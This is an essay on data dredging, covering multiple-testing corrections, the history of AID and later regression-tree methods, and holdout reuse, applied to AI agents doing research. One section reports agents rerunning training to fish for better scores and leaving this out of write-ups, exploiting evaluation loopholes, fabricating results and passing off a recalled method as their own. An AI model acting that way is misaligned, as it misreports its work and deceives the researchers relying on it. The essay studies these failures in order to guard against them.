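# Data dredging when AI agents automate interpretability and safety research

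## How a search through data produces findings that are not there

Data dredging is the practice of running many analyses on the same data and reporting the best one as if it were the only one. Researchers also call it p-hacking when the goal is a statistically significant result. The reported result can mislead even if every calculation is correct, because a pattern that would be surprising in a single planned test is ordinary as the best of several hundred. Readers who see only that result can't tell how many other analyses were tried.

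Statisticians worked on the mathematics of this problem in the 1950s. In the 1960s, a program called Automatic Interaction Detection automated the search for combinations of variables in survey data. The problem has now reached AI research, where AI agents do part of the searching in both mechanistic interpretability and safety research. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling what the networks do. Safety researchers more broadly look for ways to train and monitor models so that they behave as intended.

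A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, runs code or uses other tools, and decides what to do next based on each result. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of attention heads (parts that move information between words) that identifies the indirect object of a clause.

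### Many tests, one threshold

A significance test starts by assuming that there is no effect (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers set a threshold α, usually 0.05, and treat any p-value below it as a finding. At the 0.05 threshold, a single test for an effect that does not exist therefore has a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

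Now suppose that a researcher runs m independent tests and that none of the effects exists. Each test comes out empty, as it should, with probability 1 − α. Because the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all m come out empty with probability (1 − α)^m. In every other case there is at least one false positive:

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^m

For 20 tests at 0.05, 0.95^20 is about 0.36, so the chance is 64%. For 100 tests it is above 99%.

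Twenty tests is a small search, but searches grow quickly when they include interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as when a drug helps women but not men. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 20 single effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, or 1,350 possible tests. If all the variables are irrelevant, nearly 70 of those tests will pass at the 0.05 threshold on average. A researcher looking for network components that matter only in combination has the same problem, with far more than 20 components.

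The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive drops back to just under 5%. That chance stays at or below 5% even when the tests are not independent, as is usual for analyses of one dataset. The stricter threshold also makes weak but real effects harder to detect.

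When researchers want a long list of candidates, they often prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate features do what a hypothesis predicts, and the test detects 80% of them. With an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, the list will contain about 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so more than a third of it is wrong. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate at 5% tightens the threshold until only about one finding in twenty is false. Both corrections require a complete list of the tests that were run.

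### Picking the highest score

Much AI research involves no p-values. A team tries a number of training methods, scores each on a test set and keeps the best, but luck still affects which method scores best.

Suppose 100 worthless methods for a yes-or-no task are each right 50% of the time in the long run. If each is scored on 1,000 items, the best should score about 54%. This is because the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. With 1,000 methods, the highest is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so the best should score about 55%.

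On its own, a score of 54% on 1,000 items has a p-value of about 0.006, which most readers would consider solid evidence. A search ten times as large adds only about one point to the best score, so dredged results tend to look like modest, believable progress, and readers can't identify them from the score alone. A method with a true accuracy of 52% would usually score below the luckiest of the worthless methods, so the search can discard a real improvement in favor of a fake one. Using more test items reduces this inflation a good deal. With 10,000 items, the best of 100 worthless methods should score only about 1.3 points above chance.

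The winner in this example has overfitted, meaning its score reflects chance patterns in one dataset. Its expected score on another 1,000 items is 50%. To catch this, researchers use a holdout set, which is data they keep out of the search and use only to test what the search found. A holdout set gives less protection if they keep reusing it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that repeated interaction with a dataset can cause overfitting even when no single step looks unsound.

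### One test, many possible tests

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, described how false findings can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, a case that counting analyses would miss. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude, how to code the answers, what to control for, and which interaction to look at. A researcher who fixes φ in advance avoids this problem. A researcher who fishes computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. In the case Gelman and Loken describe, the researcher computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but makes choices that depend on the data.

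Gelman and Loken give the example of a short mathematics test that Democrats and Republicans take in two versions, one about health care and one about the military. The hypothesis is that the context affects performance. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, or if only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The pattern might also appear in neither group but in the difference between them, or depend on who counts as an independent. Each of these analyses would seem the natural one for the data in hand. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know they did not fish conclude that the problem does not apply to them.

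One reasonable reply is that a paper should report what its authors found, and that different data would rightly have led to a different paper. Gelman and Loken sympathize with this reply, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the p-value, because a result this extreme would no longer turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Gelman and Loken also grant that the problem is smaller when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. The American Statistical Association later said that valid conclusions from p-values require "at least knowing how many and which analyses were conducted". Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but said this was not enough, because one also needs to know what the researchers would have done with other data.

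Interpretability has many forks of this kind. The word *feature* can mean a single neuron, a direction in the network's activity, an element that a second network has learned to pick out, or a node in a circuit, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Hu and colleagues add that a model's activity can be broken down into features in more than one way. In activation patching, a standard experiment, researchers replace part of a network's internal activity and watch the output. Hu and colleagues warn that the results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which measure they use. An agent that makes these choices after seeing some results is in the same position as the researcher with the mathematics test.

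### Dredging and its neighbours

An AI system can falsely report success in several ways, which people often lump together. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an evaluation that contains more than one. They asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Both models got stuck and began to repeat near-identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of a model during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. This is data dredging because the scores were real but the write-ups did not account for the number of runs behind them.

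Owen and Bye call the behaviour likely reward hacking, and the label is fair, since both models' transcripts show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. It is still useful to reserve the term for the narrower case of raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, such as by tampering with the scoring code. This can be done in a single attempt. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) sorted 252 solutions from research agents by type and, after manual review, kept the label "novel" for only three. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to find a new method that held up.

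Recall is a separate problem, because a recalled method may work well on new data even though the claim to have discovered it is false. A newer model in the same evaluation, GPT-6 Astra, was probably trained on the paper. It got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the published one. It searched the starting code for the technique's name and never mentioned the source. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory.

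Fabrication means reporting a result that no experiment produced. The agent in *MLR-Bench* (2025) failed to run an experiment and generated simulated results instead. Such behaviour persisted even when the agent was explicitly told not to fabricate. Fabrication may be rarer than it looks. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, which the paper calls misattribution. Searching the files for the number does not catch this error.

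A remedy for one of these failures often does nothing for the next.

| Remedy | Dredging | Reward hacking | Recall | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the number of analyses | Yes, if the count is complete | No | No | No |
| Rerun the method on new data, with the same scoring | Yes | Only if the trick relied on the old data | Exposes memorised answers, not memorised methods | Yes |
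| Seal and inspect the scoring code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Set problems newer than the model's training data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trace each number to the run behind it | Only if the record includes discarded runs | Sometimes | No | Yes |

### What agents change

The most obvious change is that dredging has become cheaper. Time and tedium used to limit it, but agents have mostly removed that limit. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 versions of an analysis to a dataset. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, or less than two cents per version. At that rate, all 1,350 tests on the 20 variables above would cost a little over $20.

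The record of the search has also become less reliable. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) argues that analysts once had to make an effort to leave no trace of discarded analyses, whereas work done through an AI assistant leaves no auditable record unless someone sets one up. The systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) compute p-values automatically, but they do not automatically judge whether the test is appropriate or adjust for the number of tests.

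An agent can also write a fluent rationale for whichever analysis gives the best result. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other to find no such link, and they restricted both to defensible choices. The first agent reported a small association with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported an estimate close to zero with a p-value of 0.855. Because the agents were told what to find, the experiment provides little evidence about what they do unprompted, but it does show that an orderly analysis can support either answer. Reading the final report may not help much in detecting this. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing conclusions, yet 86% of the reports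 passed an independent AI review for major errors.

Agents do not always dredge data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), seven of eleven respondents expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, but the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), putting a researcher's prior belief in the prompt changed which methods the agents chose and how they presented the results, but not their overall estimates or verdicts.

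Agents could also make the old problem easier to manage, because software can log every attempt. Human researchers rarely record every analysis they try and abandon, but Miao and colleagues kept all of their agents' versions, with the code and the reasoning. Fa and Culjak observe that trying to refute a claim has become as easy as trying to support it. Agents can also help investigate Gelman's harder question of what the analyst would have done with other data. We can only guess what a human would have done, but we can rerun an agent on altered data. Miao and colleagues did this with a dataset in which they had randomly broken the link under study, and agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions.

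A log has its own risk, since it gives researchers a large set of ready-made analyses to choose from. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that they could use AI-built collections of this sort to pick the outcome they want. The log is therefore only useful to someone who asks how large the search was, including everything that went unreported; whether the winning result was selected by a score, a p-value, an instruction, or a story that sounded right; and which findings held up on data the search had not used.

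## Automatic Interaction Detection, its critics and its repair

James Morgan and John Sonquist of the University of Michigan proposed Automatic Interaction Detection (AID) in 1963. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) calls it the first published regression-tree algorithm. A regression tree sorts people into smaller and smaller groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, then predicts the same value for everyone in the same final group. AID followed a fixed procedure, so a reader can work out from the list of variables how many splits it tried.

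### Why survey researchers wanted a search program

Morgan and Sonquist (1963) argued in *Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal* that statisticians had dealt reasonably well with most problems of survey analysis except interactions. The usual methods assumed additivity, meaning that each variable adds a fixed amount to the outcome whatever the values of the others. Under that assumption, a college degree raises the hourly pay of a single woman of 25 and a married man of 50 by the same number of dollars. An analyst can add a term to the model for any interaction that seems likely, but has to think of it first. Morgan and Sonquist wanted a method that did not restrict interactions or require relationships to be linear.

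They also presented AID as a remedy for data dredging. In *Searching for Structure*, the manual for a later version, Sonquist, Baker and Morgan (1973) complained of the "cumbersome inconvenience of ransacking sets of data in other ways". They wrote that the program simulated what researchers had been doing for years, but with a strategy stated beforehand and in a way that others could reproduce.

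In surveys with thousands of respondents, anything worth looking at will be statistically significant, according to Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara in *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*. A significance test then does little to help an analyst choose among competing models, so AID ranked splits by how much they reduced prediction error. The *Search User Guide*, the manual for AID's present-day successor, adds that a small, unusual group can be highly significant even though splitting it off barely improves prediction for the population.

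### How AID grows a tree

AID begins with the whole sample as one group. For any group t, it measures the spread of the outcome by the sum of squared deviations from the group's mean:

φ(t) = Σ (yᵢ − ȳₜ)²

Here yᵢ is one person's outcome and ȳₜ is the mean of the group. The program tries every way of dividing the group in two on every variable. For each division into a left group L and a right group R, it works out how much the sum falls:

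gain = φ(t) − φ(L) − φ(R) = (n_L × n_R / n_t) × (ȳ_L − ȳ_R)²

Each n is the number of people in that group. A split scores well when the two means are far apart and neither group is tiny.

Suppose four people earn $8, $10, $18 and $20 an hour, and only the two higher earners have degrees. The mean is $14 and the squared deviations from it sum to 104. Splitting on degree leaves a sum of 2 in each half, so the gain is 100. If the people earning $8 and $18 live in a city and the other two do not, splitting on city gives means of $13 and $15 and a gain of only 4, so AID would split on degree.

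It then treats each half as a new group and repeats the search there, with all the variables available again. It stops splitting a group when the best gain falls below a preset fraction of φ for the whole sample. In Search, the successor program, the default fraction is 0.8%, and the user can also set a minimum group size and a maximum number of splits (both 25 by default). The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never reconsiders it. Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, notes that the procedure's inventors considered it second best to searching all possible combinations of characteristics, which was impractical.

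Even the greedy search is large. An ordered variable with n different values has n − 1 possible splits, because the program can cut between any two neighbouring values. A categorical variable such as region has no natural order, so the program can put any subset of its categories on the left and the rest on the right. With m categories that makes 2^(m−1) − 1 splits, since swapping left and right changes nothing and neither side can be empty. Ten ordered age bands therefore have 9 possible splits, while ten regions have 511. In a survey with ten unordered variables of ten categories each, AID has 5,110 candidates for the first split, and it searches again within each group it creates.

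Morgan and colleagues illustrate the result with the hourly earnings of 5,235 family heads. The first split separates college graduates, who averaged $19.48, from everyone else, who averaged $10.81. The next split among graduates is at age 30. Among the others, it is between married men ($12.59) and single men and women ($8.55). Nine splits produce ten final groups, and married male graduates aged 40 or over earn the most, at $28.04. City size appears in only one part of the tree, among married men aged 35 or over who had some college but no degree. This suggests an interaction, but an additive relationship can also produce a lopsided tree when a variable narrowly clears the threshold in one branch and narrowly misses it in another.

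A companion program, THAID, did the same for categorical outcomes, such as which party someone votes for. It chose the split for which the most people belonged to the most common category in their group.

### A tree grown from noise

If exactly half the population of each of ten regions would answer yes to a question, region has no effect on the answer. A survey of 1,000 people, 100 from each region, would still find differences between regions, because each region's percentage has a standard error of 5 points. A typical set of results would be 58, 55, 53, 52, 51, 49, 48, 47, 45 and 42%.

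AID tries all 511 ways of dividing the regions into two groups. The best split separates the five regions with the highest shares of yes answers from the five with the lowest, with 53.8% answering yes in one group and 46.2% in the other. This reduces the sum of squared deviations by 1.44 from 250, or 0.58%. A split chosen before anyone saw the data would reduce it by 0.1% on average, so choosing the best of the 511 made the reduction almost six times as large.

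An ordinary significance test on the two halves gives a p-value of about 0.016. That test would be valid if someone had named those five regions in advance. A test that compares all ten regions at once gives a p-value of about 0.5, which is more sensible for data with no real differences between regions.

Search's default threshold of 0.8% would reject this split. With twenty unrelated variables of the same kind, however, the best split on at least one of them would very probably pass, and the program would then look for more splits in each half. If an analyst uses the tree to predict 53.8% for one set of regions and 46.2% for the other, the squared error in a new sample will on average be 0.58% higher than if the analyst had predicted 50% for everyone. In the original data, the split appeared to reduce the error by the same amount.

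### What the critics found

Loh reports that Einhorn's 1972 article "Alchemy in the behavioral sciences" showed by simulation that AID can severely overfit. Marshall explains the title by noting that AID imposes no specific form on the relationship, so it may "make sense out of noise". Simulation suits this question because the person who generates the data knows which relationships are real, whereas someone reading a tree built from survey data does not. How often AID overfit severely in practice depended on the sample size, the number of variables and the stopping rule, which varied a great deal among users.

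Bishop, Fienberg and Holland criticized AID for ignoring sampling variability in a 1975 textbook on categorical data. AID's stopping rule, for example, compares each gain with a fixed fraction of the total, regardless of how large a gain chance alone would produce. On pure noise, a split chosen in advance gains on average 1/n of the total in a sample of n people. A threshold of 0.8% is 8 times that average in a sample of 1,000, about 42 times in the earnings sample of 5,235, and only twice in a sample of 250. The same threshold therefore keeps out nearly all noise in a large national survey but very little in a small one. Many surveys also sample people in clusters or give them unequal weights, which adds uncertainty that a simple test misses.

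Doyle raised a different problem in 1973. If two variables are strongly correlated, AID may split on one and never use the other, and a reader of the tree will conclude that the missing variable does not matter. Tree researchers call this masking. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have a degree, 500 have a professional job, and 475 have both. AID splits on the degree because its gain happens to be slightly larger. Only 25 of the 500 graduates lack a professional job, so even if the job makes as much difference to earnings among them as in the whole sample, the gain from splitting on it is less than a tenth of the original gain. The job may never appear in the tree, although in another sample AID might have split on it first and masked the degree.

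Doyle also pointed out that AID does not determine net effects, meaning the effect of one variable with the others held constant. The *Search User Guide* says that if a variable seems to matter at first but shows no effect within the final groups, this implies that it "does not really affect" the outcome. That inference is weak when two variables are strongly correlated, because it can dismiss the one that was only slightly worse for the first split.

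In 1975 Doyle and Fenwick discussed validation, which means checking whether a tree found in one sample holds up in another. Users of AID often had enough data to build a tree on one half and test it on the other, and a tree that fails this test is not worth reporting. Sonquist had himself worked on the problem in a University of Chicago thesis, published as *Multivariate model building; the validation of a search strategy* (1970). In *An Empirical Examination of the Behavior of Selected Measures of Tree and Partition Similarity*, Ecob (1978) studied AID's stability by drawing samples from the large National Child Development Study and comparing the resulting trees. It is not obvious when two trees agree, because they can make different splits in a different order and still sort people into much the same groups, so he first had to compare several measures of similarity.

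AID also tends to select variables that can divide the sample in more ways, even when no variable has any effect, because each additional split is another chance to match the outcome by luck. If AID chooses between the ten-region variable above and a yes-or-no variable, both unrelated to the outcome, it will select region well over nine times in ten, because region offers 511 splits and the yes-or-no variable offers one. Loh calls a selection method unbiased if every variable has the same chance of being chosen when all of them are independent of the outcome, which here would mean one half each.

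This bias can be extreme. Loh fitted several kinds of tree to the 1987 salaries of 263 baseball players. Two of the 22 predictors were the player's team in 1986 and in 1987, each with 24 categories. Each team variable therefore had more than eight million possible splits, or about 32,000 per player. RPART, a program that uses the same greedy search as AID, tended to split on the team variables. Teams do differ in what they pay, so these splits may reflect real differences, but with so many possible splits to choose from, RPART would probably have chosen the team variables even if teams paid alike.

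### Morgan's defence

Morgan and colleagues argue that such programs are not "mindless ransacking", because the user must specify the variables and the procedure in advance. They say the first splits are extremely reliable, but concede that the last few may easily be idiosyncratic unless the user withholds a representative sample to test the results.

The arithmetic largely supports them on early and late splits. Luck produces about the same absolute gain in a group of any size, while the gain from a real difference shrinks with the group. If the means of two equal halves of a group differ by half a standard deviation, splitting them in the full earnings sample would gain about 327 times what a single planned split gains from noise. In a group of 200, it would gain only 12 or 13 times as much, and a search through ten unrelated variables with ten unordered categories each could find a similar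 gain by chance. In the published earnings tree, the group means and weights imply that the first split reduced the sum of squares about 27 times as much as the last.

An early split in a large sample is reliable in the sense that it is very unlikely to be noise and will probably help to predict the earnings of new people. It is less certain that the same variable would come first in another sample, since two correlated variables may be nearly tied. The Search program can print the gains of the splits it rejected, so a user who checks them can see a close runner-up. Morgan and colleagues also say that after a split on one of two correlated predictors, the other frequently still has some effect. That is a fair reply to the claim that masking always happens, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the finished tree.

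Fixing the procedure in advance prevents one kind of dredging. AID makes its thousands of choices by rule, so Gelman and Loken's forking paths do not arise within a run. The best of those choices may still look good by chance, but because the procedure is fixed, a user can measure how well chance alone would do by shuffling the outcomes among the respondents and running the program again. People also choose the settings, however. Search lets its user rank the variables, impose some splits by hand, reward symmetrical trees and combine four stopping rules, and a user who adjusts these until the tree looks sensible reintroduces the forking paths.

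AID can also miss large interactions, a problem that the critics' examples of noise do not show. Suppose that treated women and untreated men recover 60% of the time, while untreated women and treated men recover 40% of the time. With equal numbers in each of the four groups, splitting on either sex or treatment gives a 50% recovery rate on both sides. Neither split improves the prediction, so a greedy search makes neither and misses the interaction. Morgan's group added a look-ahead option to find offsetting effects of this kind, but dropped it because they never found any.

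That result is reassuring for surveys of topics such as income and saving, where a variable that matters to some people usually affects the overall average. But it is an informal report based on long use, and Morgan and colleagues do not say how many datasets they searched. Offsetting effects could be more common in other fields.

Morgan and colleagues themselves call significance testing after so much searching "hardly legitimate", and the *Search User Guide* says that the program's p-values are clearly understated. The program offers them as one way to decide when to stop. The guide does object to the Bonferroni correction, saying it "vastly overcorrects" because the possible splits of one variable are not independent. Neighbouring cuts on an ordered variable do share most of their cases, so nine cuts amount to fewer than nine separate tests, but they still amount to more than one, and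 Search allows for only one.

### How far "discredited" is a fair word

The critics were right about the statistics, and nobody should take an AID tree built on data from a few hundred people as evidence that the interactions it shows are real. Marshall writes that the method nevertheless "took hold". Hawkins and Kass (1982), in *Automatic Interaction Detection*, treated AID as a family of methods that were valuable because they needed almost none of the usual assumptions. They thought its other uses overshadowed the detection of interactions. Two decades later, KDnuggets (2002) carried an announcement of a new version that was free to download.

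By Loh's account, statisticians had mostly not been interested in AID to begin with, so it had little reputation among them to lose. But the practice of reading the finished tree as a set of findings lost credibility. Later methods kept AID's basic idea of splitting the data repeatedly. Loh (2015) traces four generations of them in *Brief history of classification and regression trees*. They differ mainly in how they choose a split and how they decide when the tree is large enough.

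### CHAID: charging for the number of splits

Gordon Kass published Chi-squared Automatic Interaction Detection (CHAID) in 1980. It replaces AID's raw gain with significance tests that allow for the number of ways in which a variable could have divided the group. Loh describes the steps:

1. Divide the group provisionally into many parts, with one for each category of a categorical variable and ten intervals for an ordered one. Missing values can have a part of their own.
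2. Compare the parts in pairs, and merge pairs whose outcomes do not differ significantly.
3. Check whether any of the merged parts should be divided again.
4. Give each variable a p-value with a Bonferroni adjustment, and split on the variable with the smallest.

The adjustment multiplies the p-value by the number of ways the original categories can be combined into the final number of parts. Ten unordered categories can be combined into two parts in 511 ways and into three parts in 9,330 ways. If the categories have an order and only neighbours can merge, there are 9 ways to form two parts and 36 ways to form three.

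In the noise example, the best division of the regions had a p-value of 0.016. Multiplying by 511 gives about 8, which is capped at 1 because a probability can't be higher, so CHAID would not split on region. The adjustment would also keep region from being chosen over a yes-or-no variable merely because it can be split in more ways.

CHAID therefore meets the objection from Bishop, Fienberg and Holland, because it tests every split against sampling variability, and it removes much of the advantage of variables with many categories. The guide's complaint about overcorrection has some merit, since an adjustment that is too strict can bias the choice against those variables. The multiplier also corrects only for the possible groupings of a single variable, so someone with 20 variables still has 20 chances of a false split in each group unless the threshold also accounts for the number of variables.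 CHAID doesn't prevent masking either, because it still splits on the variable with the smallest p-value, and the runner-up may never appear in the tree. *CHAID and Earlier supervised Tree Methods* (Ritschard, 2011) describes the version in then-current software as an extension that Biggs and colleagues proposed in 1991.

### CART: growing too far and cutting back

Leo Breiman and three colleagues took another approach, called CART, in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. CART searches for splits greedily, as AID does, but it deliberately grows too large a tree and then prunes it, instead of using a stopping rule to set the tree's size. It decides how much to prune using data that was not used to grow the tree.

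Pruning requires a price for complexity. If R(T) is the error of tree T on the data that produced it, and |T| is the number of its final groups, CART looks for the tree with the lowest value of

R(T) + α|T|

where α is the price of one extra group. At a price of zero the full tree wins. As the price rises, CART removes the branch that earns the least for its size. A branch that divides one group into four and reduces the error by 9 earns 3 for each of the three groups it adds. A branch that divides one group into two and reduces the error by 2 earns only 2, so CART cuts it first. Repeating this gives a sequence of smaller and smaller trees, down to a single group with no splits.

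CART chooses among the pruned trees by cross-validation. It typically divides the data into ten parts, sets one aside, grows and prunes a tree on the other nine, and measures the error of each pruned version on the part it set aside. It repeats this until each part has been set aside once, averages the errors, and finds the value of α with the lowest average. It then uses that α to prune the tree grown on the full dataset. Each round must repeat the entire search, because if an analyst chose the splits on all the data and used the held-out part only to estimate the group means, the test data would already have influenced the splits.

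In the noise example, people in certain regions might happen to say yes more often in the nine parts. There is no reason for that pattern to recur in the tenth, so the larger trees do worse there on average, and CART will usually prune back to a single group. This deals with the overfitting that Einhorn demonstrated. It also serves Doyle and Fenwick's purpose, because every split is tested on people whose data were not used to choose it. Loh adds that pruning also cures underfitting. AID could stop at a weak split and miss a strong one just below it, whereas CART grows past the weak split and keeps it if the branch as a whole improves prediction.

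The benefit is limited when effects cancel out exactly, as in the treatment example. CART must split on sex or treatment before the other variable shows any effect. Neither split improves the fit on its own, so CART will make one only by chance.

CART partly addresses masking. For each split, it looks for surrogates, which are splits on other variables that send nearly the same people the same way. Surrogates were designed to handle people whose value on the main variable is missing, but they also count toward an importance score. A professional job can therefore score highly even if the tree only splits on the degree. The scores are themselves biased, because CART tends to choose surrogates with fewer missing values.

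Cross-validation does not make the tree unique. Marshall points out that trees grown on different subsamples can differ in structure, so the analyst has to choose among many trees. Later methods such as random forests combine the votes of hundreds of trees. This often predicts better but loses the single diagram that made trees attractive, and Marshall doubted that clinicians would favour rules that depend on a vote.

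### Choosing the variable before the cut

CART kept AID's bias toward variables with many possible splits, a weakness that Breiman and his colleagues noted in their book. Pruning can remove splits that predict badly, but it can't ensure that the remaining splits use the right variables.

AID chose the variable and the cut together, by comparing every cut on every variable and taking the best. The newer methods choose the variable first. They test how strongly each variable as a whole is related to the outcome, allowing for its number of categories, and then look for the best cut only on the most strongly related variable. In the noise example, the test on all ten regions gave a p-value of about 0.5. Comparing p-values gives region no advantage over a yes-or-no variable, because a p-value of 0.5 or less is equally likely for both when neither has any effect.

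QUEST, which Loh and Shih introduced in 1997, works this way for categorical outcomes. It applies an F-test (a comparison of group means) to ordered variables and a chi-squared test (a comparison of counts in a table) to categorical ones. It then finds the cut, and it prunes the tree as CART does. It is much faster than CART for variables with many categories because it doesn't try every subset of them.

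GUIDE, a later program by Loh, adds a search for interactions. Its predecessor, CRUISE, tested every variable alone and every pair, but it chose pairs too often because there are far more pairs than variables. GUIDE tests pairs only if no single variable is significant after a Bonferroni correction. When a pair stands out, GUIDE looks two levels ahead by splitting on the first variable and then on the second within each half. It also tries the reverse order and keeps whichever reduces the error more. In the treatment example, neither sex nor treatment would be significant alone, so GUIDE would test the pair by comparing recovery rates of 60, 40, 40 and 60%, and in a reasonably large sample it would find the interaction. Morgan's group had given up on this kind of search, which GUIDE makes less risky by restricting when it runs.

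Hothorn and colleagues introduced conditional inference trees (CTREE) in 2006. CTREE chooses its splits using permutation tests. In its simplest form, a permutation test shuffles the outcomes among the people many times and records how often a variable is at least as strongly related to the shuffled outcomes as to the real ones. CTREE can also calculate or approximate this probability without doing all the shuffles. It splits on the variable with the strongest evidence of a relationship to the outcome and stops when no Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is small enough, so it needs no pruning.

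An unbiased method can still produce a false split. Even if none of the variables matters, one of them will have the smallest p-value, and the method is unbiased only in the sense that each variable is equally likely to be that one. The correction or the pruning has to keep that variable out of the tree.

### What a better tree still does not tell

In Loh's baseball example, RPART, CTREE and GUIDE built trees that predict a single salary for each group. None of these trees used the number of years a player had spent in the major leagues, although years had a prominent place in Hoaglin and Velleman's earlier regression model of the same data. When Loh let GUIDE fit a regression within each group, its only split was on years. Career totals for hits and runs rise with years played, so masking is a likely reason the first trees left years out. If so, neither cross-validation nor unbiased selection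 prevented it.

A tree can also appear to show an interaction that its rules do not contain. Marshall examined a published tree for finding people at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. One of its high-risk groups was people over 45 with high blood pressure who were not obese, which could be read to mean that blood pressure matters in the absence of obesity. But "not obese" was there only because the tree had already split on obesity and put everyone over 45 who was obese into another high-risk group. Together, the two groups include everyone over 45 with high blood pressure, so obesity makes no difference to that part of the rule.

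Marshall describes tree growing as systematic dredging. He doesn't object to dredging itself, but he complains that trees impose no sensible structure on the search. He wants researchers to state in advance which direction each factor should work in, for instance that obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and then search only for rules that fit those directions. This makes the search smaller and its results easier to believe, but it would also miss any real effect that runs against expectation, such as a treatment that harms one group of patients.

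None of the repairs justifies inferring a cause from a split. In the earnings tree, married male graduates in their thirties who lived in the state where they grew up averaged $16.86 an hour, and those who lived in another state averaged $25.30. Morgan and colleagues concluded that "College grads need to move to a different state". The comparison is based on 329 men, so a cautious reader would first want to see it repeated in a second sample. Even if the full gap reappeared, it could arise because people move when they have a well-paid job to go to, or because graduates with better prospects are more willing to leave home. A graduate who moved without such a job offer might earn no more than before.

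## What happens when the same holdout set is used again and again

An analyst who grew an AID tree on half of a survey and tested it once on the other half got a fair result. If the tree failed, the analyst could change the stopping rule and test a new tree on the same half, but the second result was less trustworthy because the test data had helped shape the new tree. Adaptive reuse means choosing the next analysis based on earlier scores on the same holdout set. AI research agents work this way by default. They train a model, read its score, change something and try again, often hundreds of times.

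### How scores leak into the next attempt

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for k classifiers fixed in advance and scored on a holdout set of n examples:

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 examples, an analyst could score 1.6 million such classifiers and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 3 percentage points of its true value.

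Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that needs far fewer submissions. On a yes-or-no test, the attacker submits many random sets of answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final submission gives, for each item, the majority answer among the sets kept. On average, these sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. On 1,000 items, the vote should score about 57% after 100 random submissions and about 71% after 1,000, while the best single random set would score only 54% or 55%. On new items, the vote is right half the time. With 10,000 items, about 180 random submissions are enough to inflate the final score by 3 points.

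A Bonferroni correction for 1,001 tests would not fix this. Each of the first 1,000 scores decided whether a set of answers was included in the vote, so the attacker could have ended up with any of 2^1,000 final submissions, and a valid correction has to cover all of them. This is an extreme case of Gelman and Loken's forking paths. The possible error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, which gives √(log k / n) for k planned tests but √(k/n), a far larger value, for 2^k possible submissions.

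### Selecting variables from pure noise

Nobody needs to intend an attack. In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, simulated an analyst who follows a common and apparently careful routine. The analyst has 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record has 10,000 variables and a label of +1 or −1, all drawn at random, so no classifier can truly beat 50%. The analyst then does the following:

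1. Measure how strongly each variable correlates with the label in the training data.
2. Check each correlation on the holdout set. Keep the variable only if the sign is the same in both sets and both correlations are larger than 0.01, the typical size of a chance correlation here.
3. Take the 500 remaining variables with the strongest training correlations and add them up, each with the sign of its correlation, to predict the label.
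4. Measure the accuracy of this classifier on the holdout set.

The classifier averaged more than 63% on both sets across 100 runs, and the runs differed by less than half a percentage point. On fresh data it scored about 50%.

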